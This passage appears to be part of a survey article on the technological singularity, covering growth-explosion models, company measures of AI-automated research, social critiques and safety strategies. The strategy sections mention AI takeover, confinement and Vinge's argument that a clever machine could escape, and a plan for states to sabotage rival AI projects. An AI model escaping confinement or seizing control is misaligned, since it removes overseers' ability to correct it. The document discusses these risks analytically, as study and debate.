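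### Accelerating growth and infinite output

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked under what conditions AI could cause a singularity. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, take two definitions from them. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate keeps rising without limit, but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

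Full automation of production is enough for a Type I explosion if technology keeps improving. Suppose that machines can do every task, so that output is A·K, where K is the amount of capital and A is the level of technology. If people invest a fixed share s of output, then, ignoring wear and tear,

dK/dt = s·A·K

Capital grows at the rate s·A. If A rises by 2% a year, this growth rate also rises by 2% a year, forever. But A and output are finite at every date. Nordhaus's simulation behaves in much the same way, so his economic singularity doesn't require anything to become infinite.

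A Type II explosion requires a stronger feedback loop. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a version that Aghion and his co-authors used to re-examine Good's argument. In this version, a machine's capability determines how fast it improves. The explosion requires increasing returns, meaning r above 1 in Ord's equation. With decreasing returns, the growth rate falls towards zero.

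A single task that machines can't do may prevent either explosion. Suppose that treating a patient takes 100 minutes of work, and that machines can speed up 90 of them. The other 10 always need a person:

| Speed of the automated work | Minutes per patient | Patients treated, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 19 | 5.3 times as many |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 9.2 times as many |
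| 1,000 times faster | 10.1 | 9.9 times as many |
| Instant | 10 | 10 times as many |

Going from 10 to 1,000 times faster less than doubles the number of patients. Aghion and colleagues call this kind of production a "weak link" process, because the hardest task to improve limits the total. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. He still thinks it distinctly possible that AI will raise American growth above the 2% a year of the past 150 years.

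Automation could continue forever without growth accelerating. Suppose that every 35 years, machines take over half of the work time that people still put in, at almost no cost. The time a person spends on each patient falls from 10 minutes to 5 and then to 2.5, so output doubles every 35 years, which is ordinary growth of about 2% a year. In a similar example by Aghion and his co-authors, labour still earns about two-thirds of national income in the long run, even though people do a shrinking share of the tasks.

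Growth accelerates if automation removes the weak links faster than this, and removing the last one matters most. Nordhaus notes that labour productivity doubles when an aeroplane goes from two pilots to one and becomes infinite when it goes from one to none.

His own list of what AI would have to take over includes reading bedtime stories to children and selecting presidential candidates. A machine can already read a story aloud, but parents and voters may keep such tasks because they want a person to do them. A growth rate doesn't distinguish tasks that machines can't do from tasks that people won't give them, so a country could stay below any growth threshold partly because its people chose to keep some tasks for themselves.

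### Above human level, or infinite

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* defines a strong singularity as machine intelligence tending to infinity in finite time, the definition given in the first section, and a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence.

The weak definition depends on how people measure intelligence. The paper uses processor speed as a rough substitute and cites estimates of the brain's speed that range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ calculations per second. If processor speed doubles every 18 months, as the paper assumes, machines would pass the highest estimate about 57 years after the lowest. During those years, people who used different estimates could disagree about whether the weak singularity had happened.

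The strong definition avoids this problem because a quantity that tends to infinity passes every finite threshold on its scale. If the strong singularity happened, the weak one would have happened too, whichever estimate of the brain was right. Some ambiguity remains, though, because a score can be infinite on one scale and finite on another, as in Hutter's chess example.

It also doesn't make the date any clearer. In the paper's basic model, machines take over their own design when they reach human level, and their intelligence becomes infinite about two years later. If estimates of when machines will reach human level span 57 years, estimates for the strong singularity span just as many.

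As the paper acknowledges, the strong definition describes something physically impossible, so no measurement could ever confirm that the strong singularity had arrived. Anyone who wanted a warning in time to act would have to choose a finite level, which brings back the original ambiguity.

Both definitions concern what machines can do, not how much they control. A machine in a laboratory could be more intelligent than everyone while people still made all the decisions, and a much less intelligent machine could already control a country's power grid.

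### Asking researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It has asked them how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In the 2023 survey, a little over half of respondents gave the argument roughly even odds or better, including about three in ten who considered it likely or quite likely.

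The question has a clear threshold, but "could" makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone might agree that a tenfold acceleration could happen and still think it improbable. The question also doesn't cover when AI will do nearly all the research, or whether people will allow it to. The answers are now mainly of historical interest because the researchers gave them before companies released today's coding agents, which write and test software with little help.

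A forecast from August 2025 is more specific and easier to check. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, was 8%.

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) criticized earlier work for containing only opinions and proposed a formal metric. They chose nine abilities, such as creativity and reasoning, and seven achievements in AI, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess. They then assigned probabilities themselves, updated them with Bayes' theorem and averaged the results to get an 83% chance of AGI. Bayes' theorem is a sound way to combine probabilities, but the initial ones were guesses, so the result is still an opinion. Any ability without evidence counted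 as 50%, so the same method would have produced a 50% chance of AGI before anyone had built a computer.

### What the companies count

AI companies can observe the feedback loop directly, because it runs through their own research. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes a third sense of "recursive self-improvement" besides the loose and strict ones, which requires feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts recursive self-improvement as full only when AI systems can build their own successors.

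Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a less demanding threshold for its own safety decisions. The threshold is met when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, which means two years of progress every year. AI's contribution is difficult to measure because someone has to estimate what the same staff would have achieved with the same computers but without AI. In September 2026, Anthropic found that it had not met the threshold.

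That month it also published an index of how much of its research AI had automated. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The index doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the time and go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The effect could be smaller, because people spend time on supervision, or larger, because Claude may do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

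Other figures measure the pace of progress even less directly. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But code is an input to research, and AI makes it easy to write more than necessary. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's AI use rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August. His best guess is that the steep rise since late July came from access to a new model. If so, the chart partly shows how much more researchers spend when they have a better model.

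The companies report all these figures themselves. They choose what to count and when to publish it, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings in its index. Each company has reasons to exaggerate its progress to investors and to play it down to regulators, and outsiders can't correct for these biases without seeing the underlying records. The doubling threshold also raises a political question, because the company that judges whether it has crossed the threshold is the one that would then have to change its behaviour.

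### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the disputed term and ask when acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues apply the term to years of progress compressed into months, so the same events could count as an explosion under their definition but not under the stricter one.

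In the basic loop, AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms make the next AI system more capable. Cunningham and his co-authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and multiply three quantities:

- The return to research, or how much algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort. They use 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year.
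- The response of capability to better algorithms. They use 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.
- The increase in research effort from each extra index point. They have almost no direct evidence for this.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the unknown quantity must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra index point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

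To see whether this is happening, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. At that rate, each point leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, so the process dies out, as Yudkowsky's chain reaction does when its value is below one. Reaching 15% per point would have required a total gain of more than ninefold.

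The result depends on when the gains came. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, and the loop would already be strong enough. According to the paper, the return is probably rising, though it also mentions a study from early 2025 in which AI made programmers slower.

Other corrections go the opposite way. The staff probably overestimated their gains, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Faster engineers still have to wait for experiments. One estimate in the paper puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has the same weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only about 1.6 times, or 3% per point.

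The finding that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining is therefore tentative, and METR calls the calculation very loose. The definition is still a large improvement, because it is clear what evidence would change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could release, such as the share of their research budgets spent on running AI systems, which nobody outside the companies knows. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but outsiders can't work out from that whether the share is now 1% or 50%.

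A self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needs any computing power, training still needs half as much as before, and the acceleration ends. The paper calls this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

Companies could also cross one threshold without crossing another. If AI doubled the pace of research and the pace then stayed there, a company would meet Anthropic's threshold, but the acceleration would not sustain itself. If the feedback loop were strong enough, the acceleration could sustain itself while research was still only slightly faster than before.

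*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives another test, based on the work needed for each improvement. The test requires a sequence of AI systems, each of which helps build a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. A company that doubled its pace by running far more copies of the same AI system could meet Anthropic's threshold but fail this test.

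The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research, so its social effects depend on what else improves. Cunningham and his co-authors consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, might advance very quickly while hospitals and courts hardly changed. Nordhaus's tests might then show nothing for years, even though a few companies had gained abilities that nobody else had.

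The paper warns that small technical leads between companies or countries could become large differences in power, and that political elites might use a temporary advantage to capture institutions. But the condition for acceleration doesn't include power. To notice such a shift in power, a government would need to track who can use the most capable systems and how long they have them before anyone else does.

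## What the singularity would mean for people: social and critical studies

Few definitions of the singularity would help a government find out who can use the most capable AI systems, which is a social question. Since about 2008, scholars of religion, ethics, law and society have studied the social side of the singularity. Some ask why people find the idea convincing and whose interests it serves. Others assume a particular change in technology and try to work out how people would live after it.

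### A religious idea?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, published an influential version of the religious reading in 2008, under the name Apocalyptic AI. He compared popular books by Kurzweil, Moravec and others with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, and found much the same story in both, in which people feel out of place in a flawed world and expect a perfect one to replace it, where they will live in new bodies that won't decay. God brings about this change in the older writing, and evolving technology does in the newer.

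Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that Kurzweil traces accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe, calls the singularity our "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread from the Earth until it saturates the cosmos. He answered "Not yet" when the question of whether God exists came up in a documentary.

Kurzweil also holds that a person is essentially a pattern, which suggests that you could outlive your body as software. In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the volume Eden co-edited, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether such hopes were science or faith. The question is fair because, although engineers might one day show that a copy has all your memories, no measurement could show that you, rather than someone very like you, would wake up in the machine.

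In the same volume, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello criticised the reasons for believing in the singularity more than the idea itself, and did not conclude that it won't happen. They compared the belief with belief in miracles, which also concerns momentous events that nobody can now observe. They looked for a sound argument or a body of evidence for the singularity, found neither, and concluded that believers were fideists, people who rely on faith alone.

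That caution applies to Geraci's comparison too, because a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Giving sight to the blind is a miracle in the Gospels, and surgeons now do it routinely by removing cataracts. The resemblance does matter when belief itself is used as evidence. If people are drawn to stories of death and rebirth whatever the facts, the number of clever people who believe one is weak evidence that it is true. This doesn't affect Kurzweil's figures on the price of computing, which don't depend on anyone's hope of living forever.

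Bringsjord and his co-authors' objection that belief in the singularity rests on faith needs a different answer. It can be answered with evidence, and there is more of that now than in 2012. Cunningham and his co-authors give only a very loose estimate of how close AI research is to speeding itself up, but somebody who changes their mind when that estimate changes isn't relying on faith.

### Whose idea?

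The philosopher Émile Torres adds a political reading to the religious one. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that a group of twentieth-century atheists missed the meaning and hope that religion had provided and invented a substitute. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym, TESCREAL, for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The last three aim, respectively, to improve reasoning, to do the most good with limited resources, and to give great weight to the distant future.

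Gebru and Torres wrote their 2024 paper to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They trace the values behind this goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability remain widespread among the people building AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can make safe, instead of a machine that supposedly knows everything.

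Replies have disputed both the TESCREAL grouping and its claimed ancestry in eugenics. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether a label for such loosely connected beliefs tells us anything. In *Against TESCREALISM*, an effective altruist traces his own movement to the philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, and says that none of them is a eugenicist. He also argues that although some early transhumanists favoured eugenics, and some later movements drew on transhumanists, it doesn't follow that all of these movements came out of eugenics.

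He is right about the logic, though some of the links are real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", supported eugenics, and Potts coined "singularitarian" among the Extropians. But the claim about centralised power doesn't depend on this history. People can check who owns the largest AI systems and who is free to refuse them, and the answers matter just as much regardless of who first thought of AGI.

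In a 2020 paper, *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave examined the history of the word "intelligence" and argued that people had long used claims about intelligence to justify the rule of men over women, colonisers over the colonised, and one supposed race over others. Cave thought this history could help to explain the fear of superintelligence, because anyone who has absorbed it may assume that the more intelligent party will dominate.

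Explaining why people have a fear doesn't show that the fear is unfounded. Chalmers's argument needs only some ability that helps whoever has it to build better systems, so it doesn't depend on IQ testing. Cave's history is relevant to a later step, from machines that are far better at designing things to machines that are in charge. That step needs its own argument, because the best engineers in a country rarely govern it.

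The linguist Emily Bender has similar doubts about the phrase "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. It gave the funders one name for an assortment of problems and set the project apart from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field, cybernetics. People now apply the term to chess programs, face matching, translation and the prediction of protein shapes. Bender regards this as marketing, because it makes many systems built for separate purposes sound like one flexible learner. She declines to define AI and instead looks at how people use the idea to allocate money and to relate to one another.

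The funding history she describes supports her argument. Governments cut their spending on AI after critical reports in the United States in 1966 and in Britain in 1973, but researchers kept working on specific problems such as translation, often without calling the work AI. Her point about separate systems is weaker now that a single language model can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems. It is still a useful warning about sentences such as "AI will soon improve itself", which omit which system will improve what, and who will pay for it.

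### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, asked why experts disagree about whether AGI will transform society, leaving aside whether the change would be good. They worked from published texts, not surveys. Their earliest source is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to a general "Law of Acceleration". He later expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

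They sort commentators into transformationalists and sceptics, and divide each camp by how much its members claim to know:

| Camp | Weaker position | Stronger position |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AI will probably transform society (Bostrom) | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI) |
| Sceptics | Long-range forecasts are worth making, but the enthusiasts use the wrong curves (the forecaster Theodore Modis) | Nobody can make useful forecasts that far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) |

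Fisher and Severini think that three questions divide the camps:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognise it if it did?
- Over what stretch of time can people sensibly extrapolate?
- Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up?

They call these disagreements non-technical because knowing how present AI systems work doesn't settle them. Modis and Kurzweil, for example, have argued for years from much the same data. Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, and Kurzweil replies that they differ only about when the curve will flatten. Modis's own curves have failed too. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72%, and in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

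Bostrom tried to avoid such extrapolation by relying on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that this reintroduced the same assumptions, because about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the survey's organisers had run.

They are persuasive about the second question, but they go too far in saying that none of the three is open to scientific proof. They themselves cite a 2020 study that found research productivity halves about every 13 years. If that is right, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year just to keep progress at the same pace. Economists can ask whether AI adds more than that, even if the answer is uncertain. The first question may matter less than it seems, because a machine that took over most jobs would transform society whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent.

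Most importantly, they argue that if AGI does become inevitable, much of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. They therefore want historians, philosophers and political theorists to count as experts on the future of AI, alongside the people who build it.

### The legal singularity

Some writers have described what a singularity would mean for a single institution. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor in Toronto, proposed a "legal singularity" in 2016. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (Eliot, 2020) quotes his definition, in which vastly more data and better methods of inference "make legal uncertainty obsolete" and the law becomes complete. Alarie was inspired by Kurzweil, but he expected prediction to improve steadily, without an intelligence explosion.

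Suppose a courier wants to know whether she counts as an employee, with a right to holiday pay. Today a lawyer compares her position with earlier cases and gives an opinion, and if the firm disagrees, only a court can settle the matter. Under complete law, software would give both sides the answer before she signed the contract, so few such disputes would reach a judge. People who can't afford a lawyer might gain the most.

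However, law can be predictable and still unjust, as in a country whose courts always side with the government. Software that learns from past judgments can also learn their prejudices, and it has few relevant cases to draw on when a new kind of work appears. If people trust the software so much that they stop going to court, judges will make fewer new decisions, and it may end up applying old ones to a changed society.

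Critics such as the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt argue that the rule of law depends on people being able to contest what the law means. Many rights that people now take for granted began as arguments that a good forecaster would have expected to fail.

Eliot notes that Alarie's definition specifies only the end state, so machine learning needn't be the way to reach it. This is unusual, because most definitions of a singularity describe a process and leave the outcome vague. But Alarie's definition leaves open who would own the software and how anyone could change the law once nobody was uncertain about it.

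### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson used standard economics and social science to describe a whole society of ems, short for emulations, which are minds made by scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. He assumed that this will become possible and cheap before anyone builds human-level AI in another way.

Most of the consequences follow from the fact that ems can be copied. Suppose an em earns $20 an hour and its computer costs $1 an hour to run. Running another copy is profitable, so people will keep adding copies until wages fall close to $1. Employers will copy the best workers, so most ems will descend from a small number of people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the resulting population as mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals. Some copies might exist only for a single afternoon's task.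 Ordinary humans can't compete and have to live on their investments, if they have any.

Hanson expected this economy to double about once a month, and a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a human. Such an em would experience more than 80 years between doublings. Growth would feel slower to the ems than it does to us, so they would hardly notice the explosion, like the people inside Hutter's virtual world. Humans outside would see the world transformed within a year or two.

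Much of the social content here depends on the assumption that human brains will be emulated. Nobody has emulated one, and today's leading AI systems come from training on data. If the assumption is wrong, the argument about wages still holds, because people can copy any kind of software worker, but the parts about families of ems who share a human past do not.

The wage argument also requires that almost anyone can have a worker copied. Wages could stay up if a law limited copying or if ems refused to let employers copy them. Hanson mostly assumed that competition would defeat such limits. Hutter left the same political question open in his account of devalued lives.

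### Losing influence without an explosion

Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI that improves step by step and takes over more and more of what people do, without any sudden jump in ability or conspiracy among machines.

They begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Their answer is partly that people control these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly that the institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If machines replace people in these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to provide what people want.

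In the economy, companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't, and people lose influence as customers as their wages shrink. Kulveit and colleagues compare the state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers have less need to make concessions to taxpayers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position, and its automated police would never refuse an order. AI might also draft and interpret laws that nobody could follow without its help. Software could then predict the result of every case, as in Alarie's complete law, while citizens understood less of the law than they do now.

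Culture also loses a safeguard against ideologies that ruin their followers. These have tended to die out with the people who believed them, but machines could keep spreading one regardless of what happened to its human believers.

One institution cannot easily rescue another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it just as it stops needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the absolute kind, people can no longer afford necessities such as food, because machines make more profitable use of the land and energy. In the relative kind, people may become richer while they direct a shrinking part of what happens. Suppose that people direct 90% of the economy and machines direct 10%. The human part grows by 3% a year and the machine part by 15%:

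| Year | Size of the human-directed part | Share of the economy that people direct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 30 | 2.4 times as large | 25% |
| 50 | 4.4 times as large | 3.5% |

No year stands out as the turning point. Total growth never reaches 15%, so by Nordhaus's definition, which sets the threshold at 20%, no singularity would have taken place. Yet by year 50 human affairs as we know them, in Ulam's phrase, would hardly have continued.

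The social break and the technical mechanism can therefore occur separately. The scenario requires machines that eventually outperform people at almost everything, but they don't have to reach that point quickly or by improving themselves. AI research could also speed up enormously while hospitals and courts carry on as before, at least for a while.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, connects this large-scale drift with individual choices. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people who work alone, even though the teams' output reflects human values less well. Important work could then move away from those values without anyone deciding that it should. In the study's account, the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and more deeply rooted in institutions.

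Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and people put up too little resistance. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ.

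Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They suggest that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that automated security forces could predict and prevent unrest. Jedlička finds this treatment of conflict too slight. His examples are good evidence that people will resist, but weaker evidence that they will succeed permanently. The Luddites failed to stop the new textile machinery. The Swing rioters got many farmers to give up their threshing machines for years, but mechanised threshing eventually spread.

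Timing may matter a great deal. Strikes work because employers need their workers, so organised labour has the most power before the disempowerment has gone far, which is also when the danger is hardest to see.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society that people bring about because they expect a technological one. If enough voters, companies and governments act as though the singularity were coming, their bans, protests and arms races could redirect AI development before any machine improves itself. Their reaction might even prevent the singularity they expected. The religious reading is useful here because stories of salvation and doom can mobilise people whether or not they are true. But Jedlička doesn't say how much redirection counts as a social singularity, so observers could disagree about whether one had already happened.

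### Singularity studies

Some researchers call this area "singularity studies", but it has hardly become a discipline. Eden's conferences and edited volume brought together philosophers, physicists and computer scientists who didn't share a method. Another group comes from big history, which places human history within the history of the universe. Fisher and Severini discuss a collection from this group, edited by Andrey Korotayev and David LePoire in 2020, in which the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accuses Kurzweil of unscientific historicism, or roughly of mistaking a past trend for a law. In Japan, a Society of Singularity Studies published the preface to a textbook in 2024. The society is largely concerned with ethics, coexistence with AI and the redesign of social institutions.

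Fisher and Severini regard research on this scale as pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has no agreed framework for testing claims. They hold universities partly responsible, because historians and social scientists long dismissed questions about technology over very long periods, so enthusiasts in the technology industry worked on them without much academic criticism.

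## Is there an agreed strategy?

Plans for the singularity since 2000 differ on the goal, how to reach it, and when those methods would work, largely because planners expect different events. They have also had to plan without an agreed way to test claims about the singularity.

### Safety before capability

The Singularity Institute began in 2000 with a plan to bring about the singularity quickly, but within a year Yudkowsky had turned to making AI friendly. In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), Salamon, a researcher at the institute, and Bostrom, who worked at Oxford, described the singularity more exactly, as a chain of events in which AI comparable with humans leads fairly rapidly to AI far more capable than humanity as a whole.

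If the singularity is an intelligence explosion, there may be no second attempt, because a system with the wrong aims would soon be too capable for anyone to correct. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. They recommended "differential intellectual progress", in which research on making AI safe outpaces research on making it capable. Vinge had earlier suggested amplifying human intelligence.

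Success then depends on whether a safe design or superhuman AI comes first. Suppose a safe design needs 20 more years of work and superhuman AI needs 15. The plan succeeds if safety researchers work 50% faster, which cuts their time to about 13 years, or if something delays superhuman AI by six years. The plan runs into trouble when the same research advances both. Training a language model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and much easier to sell, so it isn't obvious whether that work does more to advance safety or superhuman AI.

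Other researchers had proposed many other responses by then. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, sorted them into three classes:

- action by society, from ignoring the problem to regulating AGI research or banning it
- external constraints, which limit what an AGI can reach or do
- internal constraints, which are ways of designing an AGI so that it is safe

The proposals reflect disagreements about what people can control. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called in 2000 for giving up the most dangerous technologies. His critics answered, as von Neumann had, that nobody could enforce this worldwide. People who wanted to confine the machine had to answer Vinge's objection that a clever enough machine could get out. Those who wanted to give it good aims had to say which aims and how to build them in. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested a mildly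 superhuman "nanny" that would hold back anything more powerful until people understood it better. Its builders would first have to know how to control a superhuman machine, which is the problem the nanny was meant to give them time to solve.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought many proposals had serious problems or would achieve little. For the short term, they thought it was worth pursuing regulation, merging with machines, confinement and designs that are easier to control from outside. They reported predictions that AGI would arrive in 20 to 100 years, but those dates don't show how fast it would improve afterwards. A regulator might have time to learn from mistakes if AGI improved over decades, but would have almost none if it improved over a weekend, so readers could make quite different plans from the same survey.

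### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that not everything depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. They plan for AI that can do the work of human researchers and so compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual progress into years or months. They think a century of progress in less than ten years is likely.

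They illustrate this by replaying the century from 1925 at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People land on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The decisions would be the same if everything sped up equally, but human thinking doesn't speed up with technology. They therefore offer another comparison, in which technology advances at its historical pace and everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

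The estimate comes from a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of technology = α·S^λ·A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β at 2.4, because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With effort growing by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. Raising that pace tenfold at once requires effort to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to make up for the harder ideas. Over ten years that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620 times.

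MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than this. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after AI matches human researchers, for a total increase of about ten million times. The scenario excludes any feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. They give such a loop roughly even odds of producing accelerating progress, but their forecast of a century's progress in a decade doesn't depend on it. Their "intelligence explosion" could therefore happen without AI improving itself in the way Good imagined.

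The most serious published objection concerns what counts as research effort. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that deliberate research explains only a modest part of productivity growth, and that researchers need experiments and equipment as well as thought. Their point applies directly to MacAskill and Moorhouse, though they were not reviewing them. The part of research that AI can't speed up would be a weak link, like the minutes of a patient's treatment that always need a person. If that part takes a twentieth of the time, a tenfold speed-up requires the rest to go 19 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics, so their average depends on how much of technology resembles mathematics.

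A smaller speed-up would weaken their plan less than their forecast, because institutions could struggle at three times the present pace too. They list these "grand challenges":

- takeover by AI systems
- new weapons of mass destruction
- the concentration of power in a few hands
- the lasting entrenchment of one set of values
- the treatment of AI agents and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration
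- claims to resources in space
- new competitive pressures
- damage to people's ability to work out what is true
- the use of sudden abundance
- developments nobody has thought of

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave everything on this list to superintelligence, even if they expect it to be friendly. A new weapon might arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence does. Some institutions take years to set up, and early decisions about digital minds or property in space would become precedents. Countries may agree to share power while none knows who will come out ahead, but once one is clearly ahead, it would have little reason to sign. Finally, somebody has to decide beforehand who will have access to superintelligent advice.

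Their preparations include spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, putting responsible people in charge, and building AI tools for negotiation and public decisions. Someone who thinks that misaligned AI would probably kill everyone could fairly object that effort is scarce and that none of the other challenges would matter if that happened. The objection is stronger the more likely one thinks such a takeover is.

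### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) plans for a contest between states. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They worry that one state might use superintelligence to dominate the others.

Their answer is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and quietly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, the threat should deter them all from trying. The plan also includes nonproliferation, which keeps dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors,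 and competitiveness, which means strengthening a country's economy and armed forces through AI.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, criticises the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on intelligence about a project that may not be dangerous. That attack could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

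Even good intelligence might not be enough. Suppose that 5 in every 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies recognise 90% of these but also wrongly flag 10% of the others. For every 100 projects, they would flag four or five real bids and nine or ten harmless projects, so about two-thirds of the sabotage would hit harmless projects. A software feedback loop makes detection even harder, because it could run in data centres that a company already uses for ordinary business.

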